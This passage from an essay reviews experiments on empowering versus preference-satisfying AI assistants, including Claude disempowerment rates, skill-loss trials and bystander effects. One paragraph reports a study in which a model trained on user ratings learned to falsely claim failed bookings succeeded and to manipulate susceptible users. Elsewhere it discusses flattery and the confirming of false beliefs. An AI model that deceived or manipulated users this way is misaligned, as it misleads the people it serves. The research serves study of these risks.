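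Byrnes mainly worries that a powerful AI would have a reason to change what people want, so that they never chose to use up their power. The tenant's assistant could hold back the lease or persuade the tenant that settling down was a mistake. Either would leave the tenant with 1.75 bits, and the change of mind would not lower channel capacity or goal-attainment power. Cannell replies that the AI would have no reason to change people's long-term goals, and that any workable design would have to preserve their identity. But a tenant whose assistant talks them out of a lease is still the same person by any ordinary standard, so preserving their identity would not protect their wish to stay.

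## What experiments with empowering assistants found

Researchers have built assistants designed to maximise people's options and compared them with other kinds of help in small grids, games and code editors. The empowering assistants usually performed better, but the alternatives were often weak.

### A person trapped by blocks

Du and colleagues ran the earliest of these comparisons in 2020. A simulated person on a grid tries to walk straight to a goal, but blocks they can't move are in the way. A robot can move the blocks but doesn't know where the goal is. One robot maximised the person's empowerment. Another used goal inference, and worked either from a list of two possible goals or from a list of every space on the grid. In some trials the true goal was missing from the robot's list. Each set-up had 100 trials, and a trial counted as a failure if the person had not arrived after 1,000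 steps. These are the results when the person started in the centre with a block on each side:

| Robot | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two possible goals, true goal listed | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every space listed | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
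| Empowerment, estimated by variance | 100% | 6.71 |
| Robot that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The step counts leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 covers only the half of the trials in which goal inference worked. Among robots that always succeeded, which offer the fairest comparison of speed, empowerment nearly doubled the number of steps, from 2.57 to 4.8. Goal inference was also more reliable when the person started in a corner behind two blocks, succeeding in 90% of trials with every space listed as a possible goal and in 92% with the true goal missing from the short list.

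Goal inference failed when the robot pushed a block onto the true goal. The person walked up to the block and waited, which gave the robot no further evidence about the goal, so neither of them moved until time ran out. Du and colleagues note that a robot that then switched to empowerment would move the block away, and they suggest combining the two methods. But the person could also solve the problem if they were able to point at the block or push it back. The trials therefore show how badly goal inference can do when people have no way to correct it, which is less often the case when they can type to an assistant.

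### Landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues also tested 20 real people on a game called Lunar Lander. The player steers a craft with three thrusters and tries to land it between two flags. A software copilot sees the craft's position and speed and the player's last 20 commands, but not the flags. It can replace a command if it rates that command far worse than the best one available.

Both copilots in the study earned reward for landing in the right place. One also earned a small bonus for the variance of the positions the craft could reach, a proxy for empowerment. Both had to work out, at least implicitly, where the player was heading, so the study didn't compare empowerment with goal inference.

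After 25 practice rounds, each person played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the one that received the bonus, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 versus 5.55 on a seven-point scale). Their sense of control was higher with the second copilot too (4.7 versus 3.6), but this difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Players commented that the copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters. Most people who want to land would presumably accept that trade-off, but it is a slightly odd result for a method meant to increase control.

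The size of the bonus mattered a great deal. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and kept 0.001, which led to the most landings. With that weight, a pilot that gave a wrong command 30% of the time landed in 30.7% of rounds, compared with 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 11.6% alone. The bonus made no real difference to a pilot that was slow to change its commands. The designers could choose the weight this way only because they knew the goal was to land. Without knowing what people wanted, they could not have told a good weight from one that left the craft hovering.

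### Cooking with a simulated partner

The 2024 paper *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested its method, ESR, on harder versions of the grid, with up to ten blocks. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but ended up doing about equally well. With more blocks, ESR did much better, and the older method did worse than a robot that moved at random.

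The same paper then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the part of the person, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around. The scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
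| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen. Its lead over reward inference looks largest in the cramped room, where reward inference scored 30 points less than an assistant that acted at random. An assistant that had correctly inferred that the cook wanted to serve meals should not do worse than chance, so the inference must have gone wrong. In the other two kitchens, reward inference did about as well as chance. ESR's lead over the random assistant, 22 points in the cramped room, is better evidence that ESR learned something useful. The results are weak evidence of how ESR would compare with an assistant that inferred the cook's goal competently. They also don't include an assistant trained on the game's own score, which would have shown how much help was possible.

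In one recorded round, the ESR assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. This gave the cook's choice more effect, but a cook who just wanted soup quickly might have preferred the assistant to fill the other pot. The tests involved no human players, as the paper acknowledges, so nobody could be asked which they preferred.

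### Coding with a simulated programmer

In October 2025, Ellis and colleagues tested Empower, the coding assistant that stops where the programmer has a decision to make, on 554 competitive programming problems. One language model played the programmer and added up to ten tokens at a time. A smaller model suggested continuations, which the programmer could accept or reject, for up to 50 rounds. The rivals were untrained versions of the same assistant, some of them with a cap on the length of suggestions, and versions trained to write a fixed or random number of the programmer's next tokens. A problem counted as solved if the finished program passed every test:

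| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Solved with Empower | Solved with best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, although one of its leads was two points, about the size of the standard error. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned rival, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. The average improvement over the rival trained to write the next 20 tokens is about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama, and only one of the six pairings comes close to 192%. The lower averages would still be a large gain.

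The meaning of the gain is less clear. The detailed results give no score for the simulated programmer working alone. The programmer was a model with 70 billion parameters, and it may well do better without suggestions from an assistant with 8 billion. Empower may therefore have helped the programmer, or only hindered it less than the other assistants did. The programmer also couldn't delete anything, so an accepted mistake stayed in the program. Long, speculative suggestions therefore did more harm than they would in a real code editor, which probably favoured an assistant that stops early. Finally, the model that played the programmer had also written the solutions Empower trained on. The other fine-tuned assistants shared this advantage, but an assistant for real programmers would have to work with people whose code it hadn't trained on.

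The simulation also shows why the rate at which people accept suggestions is a poor measure of help. With Llama as both programmer and assistant, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant with a cap of ten tokens, but only 32% of Empower's. Yet it solved 15.6% of the problems with the first assistant and 28.2% with Empower. Ellis and colleagues therefore proposed a score that also counts the programmer's effort. A wrong program scores 0, and a correct one scores

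0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

If a programmer read 500 suggested tokens and wrote 200 to produce a correct program, it would score 0.999^150 ≈ 0.86. Empower also had the best average on this score in all six pairings.

### A study with 18 programmers

Ellis and colleagues then recruited 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, such as moving a player around a grid with lava squares. They spent 25 minutes working alone, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was Empower with the looser threshold. The other was the same language model without Empower's training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

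| | Empower | Length-capped rival |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) preferred Empower, with a p-value of 0.015. This is the probability that at least 14 would choose Empower if each participant were equally likely to choose either assistant. The test is one-sided, and a two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided results in favour of the other assistant, would give 0.031. The data are compatible with anything from about 52% to 94% of such programmers preferring Empower, so participants probably did like it more, but the sample is too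 small to determine by how much. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance.

The difference in acceptance looks more certain, with a p-value of 0.0002, but this certainty may be overstated. Treating every suggestion as an independent trial gives about the same p-value, which suggests that the reported test did this too. Suggestions to the same person are not independent, so a few participants with strong habits could account for much of the difference.

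Participants accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, each person took roughly 730 characters from Empower and 1,700 from the rival. Even after subtracting what people later deleted, the rival would have supplied more than twice as much of the finished code. This estimate is rough because people may have accepted mainly the shorter suggestions, but it does suggest that they liked Empower because it bothered them less. They had about 190 suggestions to dismiss or ignore, instead of about 310.

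Ellis and colleagues measured what people liked and accepted, which is closer to preference satisfaction than to capacity. They do not report whether participants solved more problems with Empower or solved them faster, and they did not test what participants could do afterwards without an assistant. They also chose both versions based on what people in the pilot study tended to prefer. That is a sensible way to build a product, but it can't show that the product empowers anyone, especially since Sharma and colleagues found higher approval for conversations with more potential to disempower the user.

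Some of Empower's advantage may have come from its training on Python solutions to similar problems, which the assistant it was compared with had not received. Neither assistant could ask the programmer questions.

### Inferring one goal among very many

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest recent result for preference satisfaction. It solves an assistance game in which a person builds a house in the block-building game Minecraft with an assistant that can't see the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The pair earn a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose a point for each mistake.

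A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does, and chooses the one that should earn the most points based on these predictions.

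A simulated builder needed 245 block placements and removals alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people each build the same house several times. The participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

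In Du and colleagues' grid, goal inference succeeded only half the time when the robot considered every space a possible goal. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant coped with vastly more possibilities, so a long list of goals does not by itself make assistance fail. The ability to correct the assistant probably helped, since a Minecraft player can break a misplaced block but the person in the grid could only stand beside it. However, the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The study did not test whether the assistant could help someone build something quite unlike a house. That person would be in the same position as the person in the grid whose goal was missing from the robot's list.

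The paper includes no empowering assistant, but one of the assistants it tests resembles Empower. That assistant learned to predict the builder's moves and acted only when it was confident about the next one. It saved the simulated builder about 5 of the 245 actions. This result may not carry over to Empower, because the two tasks differ. A code editor has one cursor, so an assistant that types the predictable part saves the programmer from typing it. But two builders can work at the same time, so the assistant saves very little by placing a block its partner was about to place. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistant should complement the person's work, for instance by digging the foundations while the person starts on a wall.

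The study's measure of success is biased toward assistants that leave the person less to do. An assistant that somehow knew the plan and built the whole house would get the best possible score, even though many people play Minecraft because they enjoy building. The study also didn't measure whether anyone became a better builder.

### Influence and success in language agents

Experiments with empowering assistants rest on the assumption that a person with a higher empowerment score is better able to get things done. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested a similar assumption on AI agents. Using a method close to ESR's, they estimated how much information an agent's actions carried about later states and compared this with how well the agent did its tasks. No person was being helped, so the results are evidence about the measure,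 but not direct evidence about assistance.

Four language models attempted tasks, such as finding the price range of a printer, on four simulated websites. On three of the sites, agents with higher effective empowerment generally did better, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). On the shopping site there was no relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could navigate the site well enough but had trouble reasoning about prices. Across all four sites together, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than for simpler measures that count how many different pages an agent visits.

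In the exceptions, agents had influence but made little progress on their tasks, like the person with the board of useless switches. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, one model scored well on empowerment but poorly on its tasks because it left for outside websites in 40% of its attempts. In simulated customer service for a shop, where all the models failed at least 93% of the time, the smallest model had the highest empowerment because it kept inventing invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message.

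Song and colleagues also found that the measure could identify important moments. In one task, an agent had to find a password and log in to a shop's administration pages. Typing the correct details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing wrong ones scored slightly below zero, which is possible because the method only approximates the true value. The agent received no reward for logging in. A developer could use such jumps to notice when an agent gains access to something, even if the measure is too unreliable to serve as the agent's goal.

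### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies compared a good empowering assistant with a good preference-satisfying one on the same task with real people. A council could run such a trial by randomly assigning tenants with housing problems to have no assistant, an assistant that does what they ask, one that infers what they want and asks when unsure, or one that tries to increase their options. All the assistants should use the same language model, with the same training data and the same effort spent on tuning. Otherwise, differences in results might only reflect how hard each team worked. The group without an assistant is needed to tell whether an assistant helps tenants or only does less damage than the others.

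Some of the tenants' goals should be unusual. In the grid experiment, goal inference was the best method when the true goal was on a short list and among the worst when it wasn't, so a trial with only common goals would favour goal inference. A trial in which tenants could not correct the assistant would favour empowerment.

The choice of outcomes could also decide the result. Measuring whether tenants got what they wanted, and how long it took, favours preference satisfaction, while measuring what they can do once the council withdraws the assistant favours the capacity aim. The council should measure both and publish in advance how it will weigh them. It should not use an empowerment score as an outcome, since an assistant could raise the score through varied error messages. Satisfaction ratings are worth collecting both on the day and some weeks later. The trial should also record effects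 on landlords and other tenants, because helping one person can reduce someone else's options, a problem that *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines.

A study comparing two assistants would need far more than 18 people. If 60% of users truly preferred one of them, it would need about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference with a standard two-sided test. Detecting differences in skill after several months would probably take more participants, since some would drop out.

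The trial should also include people who want to give up options, such as a tenant about to sign a long lease. Of the tasks in these experiments, only the spacecraft landing clearly required giving up options.

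## Whether pleasing users weakens them

Most of the programmers who tried Empower preferred it to its rival, but this is weak evidence of empowerment if people also like help that makes them less capable. Supporters of the capacity aim often claim that people do like such help, and that a system tuned to please users will gradually make them less capable. For this to be true, users must approve of a certain kind of help, training on their approval must produce more of it, and it must leave them worse at judging or doing things for themselves. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately.

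### A week of conversations with Claude

Much of the evidence from real conversations comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which Sharma and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Sharma did the research while working at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers took about 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude from one week in December 2025. One language model discarded conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as routine technical work, and a stronger model rated the rest. It looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", which correspond to the three parts of Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment:

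- reality distortion, where the user could come to hold false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a conspiracy theory;
- value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments to Claude, for example by asking whether they are a good person;
- action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or actions that should express their own values, such as the wording of a message ending a relationship.

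Each conversation received a rating from "none" to "severe" for each kind. If Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic, for example, the potential for reality distortion is mild. If it tells a user that they are right about a government plot, the potential is severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
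| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. The risk depends heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in some way, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. Rates were higher when users were vulnerable, depended on Claude, felt attached to it or treated it as an authority.

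Claude did not usually push its opinions on people. Users asked questions like "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?", Claude gave a firm answer, and few users objected.

The rates are only rough. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be more than one level off only for the severe ones.

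To study changes over time, the researchers used a different sample of over 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out at about the time of the sharpest rise, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed. For instance, as assistants make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may report them, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of the sample.

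### What a potential for disempowerment shows

A conversation can have the potential to disempower someone without actually disempowering them. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The patient is worse off only if the doctor uses that position badly.

Suppose the tenant asks an assistant whether the landlord is leaving the heating broken to force them out, and the assistant replies that the landlord certainly is. Unfounded claims about what other people think or intend were the most common form of potential reality distortion in the study. But someone who reads only the conversation can't tell whether the tenant will ignore the answer, or whether the landlord really has such a plan.

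Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude, and people with false beliefs usually don't know they're false.

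None of these figures measures a loss of capacity. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. They do not count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A tenant who forgets how to write letters would not count either, as long as the assistant's letters express what the tenant means. The study therefore gives evidence about whether assistants mislead people or replace their judgement, but very little about whether people lose skills.

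### What users reward

For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who are upset, or attached to Claude, may rate it generously whatever it tells them, so the higher ratings may not mean that users liked its answers. The study could not show how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Even so, training a model on these ratings would not discourage such conversations and might encourage them.

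Users gave below-average ratings when they appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own. This is partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret as evidence of these outcomes, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

These results are stronger evidence against relying on immediate ratings than against preference satisfaction as such. A developer could ask people a week later whether they are glad they sent a message, and train the model on their answers. That would help with messages people regret, but not with false beliefs. A tenant who believes in the landlord's plot will probably still be grateful for the warning a week later.

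Developers don't train models on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models. They wrote 360 conversations designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. That answer was about as likely to be disempowering as one picked at random, so the reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowerment much on these conversations. However, the program that classified the answers was unreliable and sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

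In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage harmful habits in users who responded well to encouragement. When only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Adding safety training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations each helped only partly, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The susceptible users were probably easier to identify than real susceptible users would be, because the researchers had generated background notes that hinted at their gullibility.

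Anthropic says its newer models flatter users less than its older ones did, but that the problem remains. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship.

### What people can do after the AI is gone

To find out whether assistance costs people skills, researchers can let some of them use an AI, take it away and test everyone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had the solution to each problem and would give it on request. The other group practised without AI. Liu and colleagues then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems:

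| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, no-AI group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but those in the AI group could stay in by copying answers. When they excluded people based on a pretest instead, the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

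In the experiment with the pretest, 61% of the AI group said they used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. Those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had practised without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap, although the groups had done about equally well in the pretest.

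Someone who copies 11 answers misses the practice that the group without AI gets, so much of the gap may come from failing to learn. But people who asked for answers also scored 11 percentage points lower than on their own pretest, while the group without AI did about as well as before. Those who asked for answers may have lost the habit of making an effort, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or just been annoyed at losing the AI, especially as their pay didn't depend on solving anything. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up.

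*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a smaller trial at Anthropic, in which 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. This group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap of about 15 percentage points. That gap is 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary from person to person), but with so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

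The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while working, and fixing them probably gave them useful practice. If so, people who rely on an assistant may not get the experience they need to notice its mistakes.

As in the fractions experiment, quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. In Anthropic's account of the trial, 12 programmers relied on AI to write or fix their code, and the three groups they fell into each averaged under 40%. Another 12 asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes, compared with 19.5 for the four who had the AI do everything. However, the programmers who asked for explanations may have been more able or more interested to begin with.

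*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less. Liu and colleagues cite a school trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 worsened students' later unaided work, though a version designed as a tutor did less harm. There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. Liu and colleagues cite Budzyń and colleagues' (2025) study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, but it was observational, so something other than AI might explain its result.

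### When AI help improved learning

In other trials, people learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students who had used the tools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later. The quality of their essays changed little. In an earlier draft, Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

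*One Click Away* describes a longer trial of an AI tutor that coached students instead of giving answers. In the two-year experiment, randomly assigned students at 18 Tennessee middle schools used the learning site Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial mathematics sessions. Their achievement rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The trial tested the site and the tutor together, and the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice, so the tutor may have added little.

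A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that people don't practise what the AI does for them, but can use the time it saves to learn other things. In the fractions experiments, the AI could do exactly what the final test required, whereas in the essay experiment it saved students time on writing and the test was about the topic. A tenant who gets help with the wording of a letter might learn more housing law, but would get less practice at writing.

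These trials therefore don't show that pleasing people generally weakens them. None of the trials varied how developers had trained the assistant, so they can't show that training on approval caused the losses. The fractions experiments show a narrower problem with serving stated requests, which is that some people who ask for an answer and get it learn less as a result.

### Scoring assistants on support for agency

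A developer who wanted to avoid weakening users would need some way to check how an assistant treats them. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they expect to support human agency, which they define as people's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their actions. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour. Another language model then scored each reply by starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault on a list. These were the averages:

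| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
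| Encourage learning | guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | declines to act as, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Several of these behaviours also serve users' preferences. In the learning tests, users ask for help working out an answer without being told it, so a model that followed instructions better would score higher. In the tests on important decisions, however, the user asks the model to decide something like whether to quit a job and gives reasons why the model should make the decision, but the model loses points for doing so. Sturgeon and colleagues note that xAI's models did well on the four behaviours that tend to fit with following instructions, and worst of all on deferring decisions and maintaining social boundaries, the two that most require resisting the user.

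An average across all six behaviours would therefore mix support for agency with obedience and hide large differences between the behaviours. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models do not always do better. The best Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Companies have since released newer models, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

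People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, the typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as a target. An assistant trained to maximise them might ask a clarifying question every time the tenant wanted a letter. Each test also covers a single message and reply, so it can't show how using an assistant every Monday for a year affects someone. Sharma and colleagues' method can detect patterns within a long conversation, but they too examined each conversation separately. They have published their rating instructions so that others can apply them to other assistants.

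### Chosen delegation and unwanted dependence

Defenders of preference satisfaction can accept that people sometimes learn less with AI but question whether this is bad. A sales manager who will never need to run another statistical test loses little by forgetting how. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, which suggests that people had some idea of what they were giving up. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, so delegating the work was sensible.

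This reply is less convincing for people who are still learning. Liu and colleagues point out that students need fractions for algebra, and a child who has never learned fractions can't judge whether they are worth learning. The reply is also less convincing when the skill is the ability to check the assistant's work. A tenant may be happy never to write another letter, but if they can't tell when a letter misstates the law, they can't judge whether the assistant is doing a good job.

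Records of how people use AI can't distinguish delegation from dependence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock-formation gap", meaning that these records capture people's use of existing skills much better than their acquisition of new ones. A solicitor who delegates a routine letter and a trainee who never learns to write one may make the same request and accept the same draft.

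Tests taken without AI can distinguish a solicitor who has a skill from a trainee who lacks it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site that doesn't enforce any limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked these users to the entrants in two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding people who used it to replace practice. But such tests can't show whether the people who lack a skill want it, and some may not.

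A trial could measure both what people lose and what they want to keep:

1. Before anyone receives an assistant, the researchers ask each person which skills they want to keep or learn.
2. They randomly choose who gets the assistant now and who gets it in six months.
3. After six months, they test everyone without AI.
4. They show people their results, and ask those who had the assistant whether they would use it in the same way again.

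Suppose the tenants with an assistant end up 10 points worse at writing letters than those without. If the whole loss is among tenants who said they didn't care about writing, they have probably chosen to delegate. If tenants who wanted to keep the skill lose just as much and wish they had used the assistant differently, the loss looks like unwanted dependence.

People might also say they want a skill but be unwilling to work for it, as many do with languages and musical instruments. The researchers could therefore offer a setting that holds back finished letters until the tenant has tried a draft. A tenant who turns this on and keeps using it has shown that they really want to practise. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the tenant might not value the skill or might find the assistant too tempting. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants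 who had been told not to use AI used it anyway.

Studies of dependence should also examine what alternatives people have. In about a quarter of the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user seemed to have no working support from other people. Someone with nobody else to ask has not really chosen an assistant over other help, and taking it away would leave them worse off. Researchers should also measure how long it takes people to regain a skill. Forgetting how to write a notice would matter much less if the tenant could relearn it in an afternoon than if relearning took months and the landlord had already started eviction proceedings.

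## The power of other people

An assistant can disempower people other than its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for one manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The manager's colleagues are bystanders. The assistant doesn't serve them, and they never agreed to its effects on their work.

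### How to measure a bystander's loss

The paper measures a bystander's loss in effective empowerment, the information that their actions carry about later states. Let J_B be this information added up over time, with later steps discounted. The paper compares J_B under the trained assistant with J_B under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random:

disempowerment = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

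If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The user and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases, so the difference comes from the assistant. The measure counts only the effects of the bystander's own actions. If a robot wheels someone from room to room on a fixed schedule, that person can end up in every room but has no influence over where they are.

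Suppose a crate blocks a tenant's front door, and a neighbour lives at the far end of the same corridor. Anyone who can get out can stay at home or visit one of three shared rooms. If they choose each of these equally often, they have 2 bits of empowerment. The tenant's robot has three options:

| The robot | Tenant (bits) | Neighbour (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the crate | 0 | 2 |
| pushes it down the corridor | 2 | 0 |
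| slides it into an alcove | 2 | 2 |

A robot trained to maximise the tenant's empowerment gains nothing by using the alcove, and it will shut the neighbour in if using the alcove takes an extra step. A robot that chose at random would leave the neighbour with 1.33 bits on average, so the neighbour loses 1.33 bits compared with that robot, and 2 bits compared with one that does nothing. The size of the loss therefore depends on which robot is used for comparison, and whether there is a loss at all can depend on this too.

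Pushing the crate down the corridor is what the paper calls a local trade-off, an action that raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with the reference. The paper proves that the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if

η × δ > ε

Here η (eta) is how much more often the trained assistant makes such trade-offs than the reference does, added up over the situations it meets. δ (delta) is the smallest loss each trade-off causes the bystander, and ε (epsilon) is the most the bystander could gain from the assistant's other actions. In the corridor, the trained robot always pushes and the random robot pushes a third of the time, so η is 0.67. Since δ is 1.33, the neighbour must lose overall unless the robot's other actions could give them at least 0.89 bits.

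The theorem does little more than compare losses with gains. The user's gain explains why training produces these trade-offs, although it doesn't appear in the inequality. The trade-offs are likely wherever an assistant controls a bottleneck that other people also need, such as a corridor or a room-booking system.

### Tests in generated grids

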